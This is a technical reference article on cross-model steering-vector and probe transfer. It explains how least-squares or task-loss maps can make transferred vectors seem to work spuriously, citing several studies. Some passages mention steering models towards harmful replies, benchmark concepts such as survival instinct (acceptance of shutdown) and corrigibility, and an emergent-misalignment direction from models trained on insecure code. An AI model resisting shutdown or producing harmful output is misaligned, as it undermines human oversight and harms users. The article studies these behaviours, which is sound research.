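# Spurious success in cross-model steering and probe transfer experiments

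## How a transfer experiment works and what its success is taken to show

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has produced tools that work on a language model's internal numbers instead of its text. Two of the simplest are the steering vector, which researchers add to those numbers to change what the model writes, and the probe, which computes from them whether a text has some property. Researchers derive each tool from one model, but since 2025 several groups have tried to transfer such tools from one model, the source, to another, the target. When a transferred tool works, they often take this as evidence that the two models represent the relevant concept similarly. Sometimes it is, but a transferred tool can also work for reasons that have little to do with any similarity between the models, and the result looks much the same.

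### Activations, steering vectors and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to that list. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this as h′ = h + F(h), where h is the list before a layer, F(h) is the layer's output, and h′ is the list afterwards. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer, also called the "hidden state" or "residual stream" in papers. The length of the list is the model's width, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 3,584 in the larger Gemma-2-9B.

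To build a steering vector for sentiment, for example, researchers collect reviews labelled positive or negative, run the model on each, and record the activation at the last token. They subtract the average activation for the negative reviews from the average for the positive ones to get the steering vector, v. To steer, they add αv/‖v‖ to the activations at the chosen layer while the model generates text. Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, means that α alone sets the strength. If the steering works, the model writes more favourably.

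A probe is also a list w as long as the activation, but it is used to compute a score. The score, w·h, is the sum of each entry of w times the matching entry of the activation, and a high score should mean a positive review. The mean difference v can serve as w, but it is usually not the best probe, because a good probe gives little weight to directions along which reviews of the same class already differ a lot. The best probe can also steer less well than the mean difference, even before any transfer to another model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) took the best probe for truthfulness in each of three models and steered with it. At the same side effect, measured as the change in predictions on unrelated text, the probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did.

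### Fitting a map between two models

A vector of 2,304 numbers cannot be added to an activation of 3,584. Equal widths would not help much, because each model's coordinates are arbitrary, and nothing ties the seventeenth number in one model to the seventeenth in another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the standard argument. If we multiply all activations at one layer by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the layers that follow, the model's output stays the same for every text, but every steering vector at that layer consists of different numbers. The normalisation steps in real models restrict these changes to rotations and a uniform change of scale, but a rotation can still mix each entry with all the others.

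Researchers therefore fit a map. They run both models on the same texts, which gives pairs of activations, and look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_target ≈ M h_source + b.

Ordinary least squares picks the M and b that minimize the total squared error. For the two Gemma models, M has over eight million entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the sample, so many studies use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries. They choose the size of the penalty by the error on texts left out of the fit. The fitting data vary widely between studies. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts, meaning ordinary text without concept labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 5,400 everyday questions for their basic map, and Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of general text for theirs. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025),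 in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their least-squares map only on the vectors each model uses to score the words of its vocabulary, without any activations.

Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter choice that permits only rotations and reflections, so it preserves lengths and angles. It has a closed-form solution. After both sets of activations are centred, the map is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of their cross-covariance matrix. If the models have different widths, the map rotates a matched subspace and cannot fill the rest of the larger space. The restriction may reduce performance only slightly. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models, using for each word the vector that most raises the model's tendency to produce it. They then steered with words left out of the fit and compared the resulting shifts across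 the vocabulary with those from the target's own vectors. The rotations achieved 92% of the agreement that a ridge map did.

A small neural network is among the most flexible maps. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) blend several source layers, project the blend to the target's width and add the output of a two-layer network, all trained to reproduce the target's activations. Some model-stitching studies instead train the map on the target's predictions, which changes what a success can mean. When the map is nonlinear, adding the same vector to two source activations can produce two different displacements in the target. The vector then has no single counterpart in the target, so anyone using the map has to pass whole activations through it.

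### The two transfer rules

For maps of the form Mh + b, the rule for steering vectors takes one line. Steering moves a source activation from h to h + v. The corresponding target activation moves by

M(h + v) + b − (Mh + b) = Mv.

A steering vector is a difference between mean activations, so the offset b in the source-to-target map cancels, and transferring the vector only requires multiplying it by the map's matrix. Armstrong and colleagues instead map the concept texts' activations first and then take the difference of means, which gives a vector with the same direction, though its length may differ.

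A probe needs the opposite map. In the target, the researcher has target activations and wants the score that the source probe would have given. So she fits a second map, h_source ≈ N h_target + c, and substitutes:

w·h_source ≈ w·(N h_target + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_target + w·c.

The transferred probe is Nᵀw, where N is the target-to-source matrix. The remaining term, w·c, shifts all scores equally, so it does not change their order and matters only for a fixed threshold. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stated both rules and trained their two maps together, with a penalty that pushes each towards inverting the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately. N is not an exact inverse of M in either case, since none exists when the widths differ.

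A two-dimensional example shows why the rules differ. Suppose a text with source activation (x, y) always has target activation (2x + 5, y). The steering vector (1, 1) moves a source activation from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the matching target activation moves from (7, 0) to (9, 1). The transferred vector is the difference between those two target activations, (2, 1), because the offset of 5 cancels in the subtraction. Bello and colleagues print a formula that keeps the offset. Here it would give (7, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate. It would even turn a source vector of zeros into (5, 0), which would shift the target model's activations without representing any concept.

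The probe (1, 1) gives the score x + y. Reversing the map halves the first target number and subtracts 2.5, so the carried probe is (0.5, 1). The steering rule would have given (2, 1).

| | Source activation | Source score | Target activation | Score with (0.5, 1) | Score with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (7, 0) | 3.5 | 14 |
| Review 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | (5, 2) | 4.5 | 12 |

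The correct rule raises both scores by 2.5 and so keeps the second review ahead, while the wrong rule reverses the order. When the target stretches an axis, a steering vector's displacement along that axis has to grow, and a probe's weight on it has to shrink. A pure rotation stretches no axis, so both rules give the same vector. Ridge maps do stretch axes, and Sadeghi and Becker report that probes and steering vectors each transfer well only under their own rule.

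### What "it works" may mean

A paper that reports successful transfer may be making any of three claims, and it's not always clear which.

The weakest claim is that the vector is useful in the target. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, carried a direction from a model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger models of the same Qwen3 family, up to 235 billion. At every size tested, the direction shortened the output and reduced the number of paragraphs in which the study's detector found doubt. That may be all that matters to someone who wants shorter output. But how useful it is to transfer a vector depends on the alternative. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a direction for refusal (declining harmful requests) is easy to rebuild in the target from the same prompts, but their transferred probes for correct answers and for sentiment beat anything they could build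 from the target's activations without labels.

A stronger claim is that both models encode the concept along directions that an independently fitted map matches. A map counts as independently fitted only if neither its fitting data nor its training objective supplies the target's own concept direction. Sadeghi and Becker argue that since their maps were fitted without concept texts, a direction carried across by the map can work only to the extent that the two models encode the concept along matched directions. They add that this tests what a direction does in the target and doesn't show that the two representations are identical. Other groups draw stronger conclusions from similar results. Bello and colleagues take successful steering as evidence for a representation space shared across models, and Chen and colleagues read their results as support for "weak universality", the idea that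 models trained on the same data share features despite differing in size.

Claims of this kind, if they hold at all, hold only for particular concepts. Chen and colleagues took vectors that control the reply language in Gemma-2-2B and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. The transferred German vector produced German in 83% of replies, compared with 85% for the larger model's own German vector. The transferred Greek vector produced Greek in only 4%, compared with 87% for the larger model's own. Both tests used the same models and map, so an average over languages would not accurately describe either result.

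The strongest claim is that both models use the same mechanism, meaning that corresponding computations produce the concept and act on it. Armstrong and colleagues call the transfer of their refusal direction evidence that "the mechanism corresponds", and Murphy and Brostow suggest that models converge in how they act on the world as well as in how they represent it. Their evidence is richer than a single steering success, because they compare the shifts in 2,499 words other than the one they steer towards. But they still intervene at one layer and measure changes at the output, and different computations could connect the two. A result from Chen and colleagues also gives reason for caution. They took a feature that switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in GPT-2 small and transferred it to GPT-2 medium. There it still switched off a head, but it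 also acted as a feature that switches attention on, which they found "somewhat mysterious".

### Spurious success

A success is spurious as evidence for a claim if the effect would have appeared even if the claim were false. The same result can therefore be sound evidence for one claim and spurious for another.

Suppose researchers fit the map on positive and negative reviews instead of neutral text. Least squares will then tend to map the difference between the two groups in the source model to the difference between them in the target, which is the target's own steering vector. The transferred vector makes the target write favourably, so it is useful for steering, but this success is spurious as evidence that an independent map matches the two models' sentiment directions. A source model that distinguished the reviews by another trait, such as length, could have produced the same effect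 if length and sentiment were correlated in the fitting data.

A transferred direction can also seem useful when it isn't. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed that mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much, so the effect was no reason to transfer that particular direction.

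Such effects can enter at each choice the researcher makes, and the choices come in a rough order. She first picks the fitting data, neutral or concept text, and then the kind of map and what it is trained to reproduce. Next comes the comparison. A random vector shows what any push would do, and the target-native vector, computed in the same way from the target's own activations, shows what was attainable. Many studies combine the latter with a zero point in a transfer ratio:

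(E_transferred − E_0) / (E_native − E_0),

where E is the measured effect and E_0 its value without steering or, for a probe, at chance.

The experimenter then chooses the layer and the strength. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth, whereas Bello and colleagues, in their refusal experiment, searched over layers and strengths and fitted the map after finding two layers that worked. Finally, the experimenter chooses the prompts and the measure. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker cut a review short, append "Overall, the experience was" and compare the odds of positive and negative words as the next token. A vector can shift those odds a lot without the model having to write a favourable review.

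## When the map already contains the target's own steering vector

The researcher first chooses which texts to fit the map on. Using the concept texts, which define the steering vector, can determine the result before she steers anything. They are an obvious candidate because she has already run them through the source model to get the vector, and a map that fits them well should handle that vector well. But if she fits the map by ordinary least squares and has fewer texts than the source model's width, the transferred vector will normally be the target's own steering vector. This holds for any source model, even one whose activations are random numbers.

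### Why least squares returns the native vector

The matrix X holds the source activations for the n concept texts, with one row per text, and Y holds the target activations for the same texts in the same order. The source's steering vector is a weighted sum of the rows of X, where each positive text has weight 1/n₊, each negative text has weight −1/n₋, and n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two groups. If the row vector w contains these weights, the source vector is wX and the target-native vector is wY. Both use the same w because the labels belong to the texts and not to either model.

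Texts are rows here, so the map multiplies from the right: XT ≈ Y, where T is the transpose of the earlier matrix M. Leaving out the offset for the moment, the least-squares solution is T = X⁺Y. X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, a stand-in for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The transferred vector is

(wX)T = w(XX⁺)Y.

If no row of X is a linear combination of the others, which requires n to be no larger than the source width, then XX⁺ is the identity matrix and the right-hand side is wY. With so few texts, the map sends every source activation exactly to its partner in the target. Because the map is linear, it also sends any weighted sum of source activations to the same weighted sum of their partners, and the steering vector is such a sum.

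Two texts are enough for an example. The source model has three numbers per activation, the target has two, and text 1 is the positive one:

x₁ = (1, 0, 2), y₁ = (3, 1)

x₂ = (0, 1, −1), y₂ = (−1, 2)

The source vector is x₁ − x₂ = (1, −1, 3) and the native vector is y₁ − y₂ = (4, −1). Least squares gives a map with the rows (2/3, 1), (1/6, 2) and (7/6, 0). Applied to the source vector, it gives

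1·(2/3, 1) − 1·(1/6, 2) + 3·(7/6, 0) = (4, −1).

If we replace the source activations with (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), chosen without looking at the texts, the new map has the rows (0.6, 0.2), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). The new source vector is (5, 0, −1), and the map turns it into (3, 1) − (−1, 2), which is (4, −1) again, because the source activations serve only to tell the two texts apart.

An offset hardly changes this, because it cancels as before and raises the limit on n by only one. Calling the fitting texts "unlabelled" doesn't help either, because least squares never uses the labels. They enter only through w, after the fit.

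### Larger samples, ridge penalties and principal components

With more texts than dimensions, the map can't fit every pair exactly, and XX⁺ is no longer the identity. The transferred vector becomes

w(XX⁺)Y = s·wY + uY.

Here s is the R² (the share of label variation explained) of a linear regression that predicts a text's label from its source activation. The leftover weights u are uncorrelated with the labels. The mapped vector therefore still contains a fraction s of the native vector, and s depends on how well the source activations predict the labels, for whatever reason. If the source encoded only a review's length, and length had a correlation of 0.8 with the label, s would be 0.64.

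For random source activations, s is on average the source width divided by n. With 4,000 random numbers per text and 8,000 fitting texts, the transferred vector would be about half of the native vector plus the mixture uY. With thousands of texts and a strong concept, that mixture tends to be small compared with the concept difference, so the direction stays close to the native one. Rescaling the transferred vector to a fixed length before steering also undoes the shortening. A nonlinear map can memorise even more texts.

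A ridge penalty λ weakens the identity but doesn't remove it. The formula becomes wK(K + λI)⁻¹Y, where K = XXᵀ holds the dot products between the texts' source activations. The penalty multiplies the component of w along each eigenvector of K by k/(k + λ), where k is the corresponding eigenvalue. In the example above, λ = 1 changes (4, −1) to (3.5, −0.5), and the cosine between the two is still 0.99. When random activations have many more dimensions than there are texts, the eigenvalues are roughly equal, so the penalty mostly shortens the vector. Real activations have a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the penalty may change the vector's direction more for a real source than for noise.

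Choosing the penalty by error on held-out texts is good practice, but it does not prevent spurious success here. With a random source, it would select a very large penalty and shrink the map almost to zero. Rescaling would then restore the size of a mapped vector that points in nearly the native direction. The map's error on the held-out texts would reveal the problem, because it would be about as high as the error from always predicting the average.

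Some studies use the first principal component of the differences between paired texts instead of the mean difference. This component is also a weighted sum of the source's differences, so an exact map turns it into the same weighted sum of the target's own differences. The source determines each pair's weight. If its differences mostly point the same way, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the target's mean difference. If the source is random, the weights have mixed signs and the target's differences partly cancel, so success is no longer guaranteed.

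### A published case

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred vectors for eleven concepts between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They used the mean difference for seven concepts and the first principal component for the other four (harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear). Their map is X⁺Y, without an offset. In the main experiment they fitted it on the contrasting texts that define the concept, which they say aligns the map best with that concept. Applying the identity to their results is this reference's own analysis, not a published criticism of the paper.

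The condition on n is easily met. The data sets range from 128 entries for harmfulness to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy. If each entry is a pair, the largest fit uses 2,000 texts, while the widths are 3,584 for Qwen2-7B and 4,096 for the two Llama models. The texts must also have independent activations. Exact duplicates would do no harm, because they have equal activations in both models. But many of the texts share a format and end in one of a few answer tokens, so some activations may be nearly dependent. Routines that compute a pseudo-inverse usually discard directions whose singular values fall below a cutoff. The resulting vectors should therefore be close to the native ones, though perhaps not exactly equal.

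The table gives results for Llama2 with vectors from Qwen2. The scores are the probability, in percent, that Llama2 assigns to the answer showing the concept, across 50 test questions per concept. "Corrigibility" is willingness to accept correction, and "survival instinct" measures acceptance of being switched off.

| Concept | Unsteered | Native vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept | Random map |
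|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 30.06 | 75.18 | 73.11 | 79.02 | 51.78 |
| Corrigibility | 63.80 | 91.20 | 91.36 | 73.58 | 47.23 |
| Hallucination | 81.41 | 89.61 | 89.75 | 89.71 | 49.88 |
| Myopic reward | 74.64 | 73.27 | 73.04 | 79.56 | 51.31 |
| Survival instinct | 33.86 | 60.00 | 59.95 | 61.10 | 42.50 |
| Sycophancy | 69.18 | 70.08 | 70.03 | 73.40 | 50.47 |
| Refusal | 74.24 | 88.71 | 88.57 | 81.79 | 47.54 |

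When the map is fitted on the same concept, the transferred vector raises the corrigibility score from 63.80 to 91.36, while the native vector raises it to 91.20. For survival instinct, the transferred vector raises the score from 33.86 to 59.95, and the native vector raises it to 60.00. Of the 42 such scores across all three targets, 32 are within half a point of the native score, and the largest gap is 2.07 points. Llama2's own vector for myopic reward lowers the score slightly, and so does the transferred one. Huang and colleagues report failures in 4 of 216 cases, but 216 counts every entry in their main table, and only 108 of those are transferred scores. Ten of the 108 are worse than the unsteered score, and in all ten cases the native vector also does worse than no steering.

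This pattern is expected if the map returns the native vector, but real alignment would also produce it. If the two models encoded corrigibility along matching directions, a good map would find the match, and the transferred vector would have the same effect as the native one, including its failures. These rows therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the fit with random source activations could, at least for the seven mean-difference concepts, because randomizing the activations would remove any real correspondence between the models but leave the identity intact.

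The same problem affects the paper's finding that vectors from a weak model can steer a stronger one. At its best strength, Qwen2-0.5B's harmfulness vector made that model produce harmful text in 54% of replies. Transferred to Qwen2-7B, it produced harmful text in 88%, the same as Qwen2-7B's own vector. The small model's width is 896, well above the 128 entries (or 256 texts) in the harmfulness set, so the map could supply most of what the target needed. Alternatively, the small model's vector may have been good and the model just bad at writing harmful text, as Huang and colleagues' reading would suggest. The 88% score is consistent with either explanation. For the four largest concept sets, with 903 to 1,000 entries, the small model's width is below the number of texts, and the identity holds only in part.

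### The paper's own tests

Huang and colleagues ran several tests of how much the map matters, and each rules out something different.

In one test, they added the source vector to the target without a map, which is possible only between the two Llama models because their widths are equal. Corrigibility fell from 63.80 to 56.01 in Llama2 and from 81.58 to 48.11 in Llama3.1. This rules out that the two models happen to share coordinates. In another, they replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, and most scores landed near 50% (last column of the table). By their count, steering in these two tests failed to beat the unsteered model in 23 of 35 comparisons. In the other 12, the unsteered score was well below 50% and rose to about 50%, which they attributed to chance, since each question has two answers.

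The random map therefore rules out the possibility that an arbitrary vector would move the answers towards the concept, but it is probably a weak test of this. The distances the paper reports between fitted and random maps, 3,832 to 4,117, are about what entries of unit variance would give for matrices of this size. Such a matrix makes a vector about sixty times longer. If the steering test used the same kind of matrix, the steering vector may have been long enough to reduce the answers to chance whatever its direction.

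Neither test can detect leakage, because both remove the fitted map, which is where the target's own vector would be. A shuffled map, which many studies use as a control, can't detect it either. If the researcher shuffles the pairing of source and target activations and then fits the map exactly, the transferred vector is the target's mean difference computed with shuffled labels. In the two-text example, swapping y₁ and y₂ gives (−4, 1), the opposite of the native vector. With hundreds of texts, the shuffled difference will usually have little effect, so the control fails to steer and the study appears to pass, even if the unshuffled map would have returned the native vector from pure noise.

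Huang and colleagues address this problem much better by transferring one concept's vector with a map fitted on another concept's texts. The identity no longer applies, because the texts used to fit the map don't define the vector. If the source were random, the transferred vector would be an arbitrary mixture of the other concept's target activations.

In five of the seven rows of the table, the score is still at least as high as the native one. This is evidence of a correspondence that extends beyond the fitting texts. However, Huang and colleagues used the same multiplier throughout instead of matching the vectors' lengths, so a score above the native one may only reflect a longer vector. In the other two rows, the transfer ratio falls substantially, from 1.01 to 0.36 for corrigibility and from 0.99 to 0.52 for refusal.

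Harmfulness shows the largest drop. Averaged over the six pairs of models, the share of harmful replies was 94% with maps fitted on the harmfulness texts and 51% with maps fitted on another concept, against 0 to 4% without steering. With the maps fitted on another concept, the share ranged from 32% (Llama3.1 to Qwen2) to 94% (Qwen2 to Llama2). The drop occurred even though the researchers chose a new steering strength by hand for each case. For Llama2 to Qwen2, they raised the multiplier from 4 to 20, and the harmful share still fell from 90% to 42%.

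The results for written answers are less encouraging. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 0 to 10 for the seven concepts in the table. When the map came from another concept, 16 of the 42 ratings were below the unsteered ones, compared with 6 of 42 for same-concept maps. Over all measures, the paper reports 17 failures in 216 cases, but 22 of the 108 transferred scores in its table are worse than no steering.

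A smaller effect here does not prove that the larger one was spurious, because even a good vector may lose part of itself in the mapping. The map X⁺Y sends to zero every source direction that its fitting texts do not cover, and 2,000 texts leave at least 1,584 of Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions uncovered. Conversely, an effect that survives may still be spurious if the map was fitted on a concept similar to the target. A map for fear fitted on happiness texts would still have learned from emotional contrasts, and willingness to accept correction is close to willingness to be switched off.

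Huang and colleagues attribute the success across concepts to the similarity of the maps. Maps for different concepts score 0.87 to 0.95 on SSIM, an image similarity measure applied here to the matrices, while random matrices score 0.05 to 0.13. I find this less persuasive than the steering results because every map was fitted without an offset, so each must send the average source activation to the average target activation. Those averages may be similar across concepts with similar formats. The maps could agree on that large shared part while differing on the small part that carries the concept. Huang and colleagues also infer rotations and flips from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, but the orientation of a t-SNE plot is arbitrary, so a flip between two plots carries no information.

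### Fitting on other texts with the same contrast

A map's training data can contain the contrast even if researchers exclude the texts used to build the vector. If they fit the map on one set of positive and negative reviews and test it with a vector built from another set, the map can't rely on memorised pairs, so a random source would fail. But the map still learns how the target represents the difference between positive and negative reviews, so a source that tracks only a correlated trait, such as length, could succeed.

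Armstrong and colleagues varied the fitting texts in this way for the refusal direction. A map fitted on everyday questions recovered 54% of the native effect. Adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, without labels, raised this to 102%, and fitting on those 512 instructions alone gave 101%. Adding just 16 of each kind to the everyday questions also gave 102%. When the added instructions came from other data sets, recovery was 88%. A map fitted only on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, recovered 2%.

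They explain this by coverage, meaning that a linear map can carry a direction only if the texts used to fit it vary along that direction. They prove that if two models correspond linearly on the fitting data, the error of the transferred direction depends only on the part of it that those data don't cover. Coverage is surely part of the explanation, as the GSM8K result suggests. But with 512 texts and widths of 1,536 or more, a linear map can fit almost any pair of models on the sample, so the proof's premise is easy to satisfy. Their coverage score doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because it uses only the source activations and the penalty. A random source would also score close to 1 if the texts used to compute its vector were among the fitting texts and the penalty was small.

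Either leakage or coverage could explain the rise from 54% to about 100%, so the 54% is better evidence that an independent map matches the two refusal directions. The 88% shows that the result doesn't depend on memorising particular instructions. Random source directions sent through the everyday-question map recovered nothing, which rules out a generic effect of mapped vectors but not leakage from the added instructions.

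Sometimes the contrast is between two versions of a model rather than two groups of texts. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four small models on insecure code, and the models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. The direction was the retrained model's mean activation minus the original model's, over the same 115 prompts. A ridge map fitted on both versions would contain the target's own direction, while a map fitted only on the originals would not include the contrast. Syed describes the fitting data as "aligned activations", which could mean either paired activations or activations from the original, aligned models. The results are evidence against a complete leak, since native directions separated the two versions with 99.6% accuracy but the direction transferred from Qwen to Gemma reached only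 23%.

### Keeping the contrast out of the fit

The most direct remedy is to fit the map on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker did this, and their transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect. But their maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48 to 70% on unseen neutral text. A low transfer ratio under a neutral map may therefore be due to the map's poor fit rather than a difference between the models.

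Neutral text should also be broad and resemble the concept texts in format. Armstrong and colleagues included 600 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, in their everyday fitting data, yet that map recovered only 16% of the gain from their correctness direction on ARC. They computed the direction from questions followed by a candidate answer, but the fitting data had the questions without answers. Researchers can fix such a mismatch without adding the contrast by including neutral questions with neutral answers. They should report the map's error on both neutral and concept texts so that readers can see how much the map may have lost.

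Another remedy is to hold out whole concepts. Murphy and Brostow fitted their language-model maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no stems with the fitting words. For image classifiers, they also removed the test classes' neighbours in WordNet, a database of related word meanings, from the fitting data. Huang and colleagues' data would allow a similar design. Fitting on ten concepts and testing on the eleventh would give at least 4,597 entries per map, several times as many as any single concept has. Closely related concepts, such as happiness and fear, would have to be held out together.

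A test with random source activations is easy to do because it needs no second model. The researcher gives each text a list of random numbers with the source's width and typical size, and uses the same list wherever that text occurs. She keeps the target activations and labels unchanged. She then computes the source vector from the random lists, fits the map with the same method and penalty rule, and steers the target at the same strength. It is better to repeat the test with several sets of random lists than to rely on one. If the random source steers about as well as the real one, the effect came from the target's activations and the labels.

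If the random source fails, the map hasn't simply memorised the target's vector, but it may still have learned the contrast from similar texts. To test this, one could add some real information to the random numbers, such as the length of each text or a count of common words, and run the procedure again. If this source steers the target towards favourable reviews as well as a language model's activations do, then the original success required only a source that contains text length or word counts, and it is no evidence that the two language models represent sentiment alike.

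## Maps trained through the target model, and maps that are too flexible

Keeping the concept out of the fitting texts does not guarantee an independent map. A map can also learn the target's concept direction if researchers train it to make the target give the right answers. And a flexible enough map can compute the concept from whatever information about the text the source activations retain, even if the source model has learned nothing. The best evidence for both problems comes from image classifiers and from attempts to find algorithms inside a single network, rather than from language-model transfer.

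### Two objectives for the same map

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of a source network to the later layers of a target network, freeze both, and train only a map between them. If the combined network performs about as well as the target alone, they count the two networks' representations as similar where they were joined. A steering transfer has the same parts, but it sends a single vector through the map.

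There are two common ways to train the map. Direct matching makes it reproduce the target's activations, as least squares and ridge regression do. Task-loss training never compares activations. It feeds the mapped activation into the target's remaining layers, G, and penalizes wrong answers:

minimize L(G(M h_source + b), y),

where y is the correct answer and L is the loss. Papers use the word "stitching" for both, so a reader has to check which objective a study used.

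A single training step shows how the target's steering directions enter the map under task loss. Gradient descent changes M by

−η Σₖ gₖhₖᵀ,

where hₖ is the source activation for text k, η is the step size, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mapped activation. The vector −gₖ is the direction in which a small push reduces the loss fastest. If the task is to label reviews, −gₖ pushes the target towards "positive" for a positive review and towards "negative" for a negative one. For a source steering vector v, the transferred vector Mv therefore changes by

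−η Σₖ gₖ(hₖ·v).

With centred activations, hₖ·v is usually above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones. The sum therefore adds the pushes towards "positive" and subtracts the pushes towards "negative", which gives a steering vector built from the target's own gradients. The source supplies only the weights hₖ·v, and any source that separates the two groups of reviews will supply suitable weights.

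Training on next-token prediction over neutral text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the next word is "excellent", the gradient still pushes the target towards "excellent". But the same map has to work for every other word, so the source must carry much more information than one label.

### Task-loss training in image classifiers

The first warning came when Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) joined a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and, oddly, still got high accuracy (*Model Stitching*). In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) then compared the two objectives directly. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks (a convolutional design) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the random starting weights within each type.

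They tested whether each layer was most similar to itself within one network, and to its counterpart in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method gave the right layer. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by the accuracy of the stitched network or by the error that remains between mapped and real activations.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
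|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Maps trained with task loss often failed to match a layer with itself, although the correct map in that case is the identity. Balogh and Jelasity initialized every such map with the direct-matching solution, which does match a layer with itself, so the task-loss training must have caused the failure.

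To see what the training did, they built a detector for each layer that distinguishes the target's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detector completely separated the task-loss activations from the real ones, even while the stitched network classified images very well. The map produced activations that the target never produces on its own but that still lead to the right answer. Under direct matching, high accuracy came with normal-looking activations.

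The transformer columns are the relevant ones for language models, which are also transformers. Between two transformers, direct matching judged by accuracy was barely better than guessing. Even CKA, a standard measure that compares two sets of activations without a map, identified only 35% of the counterparts. Direct matching avoids the failure specific to task loss, but it does not reliably show which layers correspond.

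Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching can succeed when two networks use different information. They made images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where both the digit and the colour indicate the class. They trained one network to use only the digit's shape and another to use only the colour, then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five joining points they tried.

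The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a source on plain patches of colour, joined it to a target trained on greyscale digits, and used only colour patches to train and test the map. The target alone classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every point, even though the images contained no digits.

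They then removed the source network. They drew one random vector for each class, added noise to make many samples around it, and trained a map from these samples into the target. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the map reached 96.6% accuracy when they joined it before the third block and 100% at later points, but stayed below 5% before the first and second blocks. The network itself reaches 76.1% on real photographs.

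Smith and colleagues explain these successes by clustering. If the source activations form one clump per class, the map only has to send each clump to activations that make the target give the required answer. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the random vectors so that the clumps overlapped. A further test shows that it matters little which class is paired with which answer. They stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels, so that an image of 7 counted as an 8. The map learned the shifted labels too, especially at later layers.

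Some of their examples are less surprising than they sound. They joined a photograph network to one trained on recordings of birdsong, and the combined network classified photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's own 78.0% on birdsong. But this happened only when they placed the map just before the final classifier, with almost none of the birdsong network left after it. Together, the map and that classifier are little more than a new classifier trained on photographs.

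All these networks choose among a fixed set of classes, so the results apply most directly to language-model experiments with a similarly narrow task. If a researcher trains the map until the target answers "positive" or "negative" correctly, two clusters of noise should be enough to produce a working steering vector. Those clusters carry no information about the next word, so they could not make the target predict ordinary text. A map trained on next-token prediction over broad text is therefore better evidence, though it can still send activations to regions of activation space the target never uses.

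Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity think task loss can still provide evidence that two representations differ, since such a forgiving method should succeed if any method can. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good map. The objection seems right for a single failure, especially as Smith and colleagues trained their own maps on photographs for only 20 passes through the data and tuned no settings.

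### Cues that neither network had met

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) tested whether a map can exploit information that neither network had learned to use. They joined the front of a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the back of one trained on CIFAR-10. They added coloured pixels to the CIFAR-10 images, with a different colour for each class. Neither network had been trained on images with these pixels, so only the map could have learned to use them.

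After training the map on these images, they measured how well the stitched network's predictions agreed with the target's. They then repeated the measurement on test images with the colours reassigned to the wrong classes. A large drop in agreement means the map relied on the pixels. Agreement dropped sharply with every training objective, including direct matching, and the drop was largest when the pixels for each class also had a fixed position.

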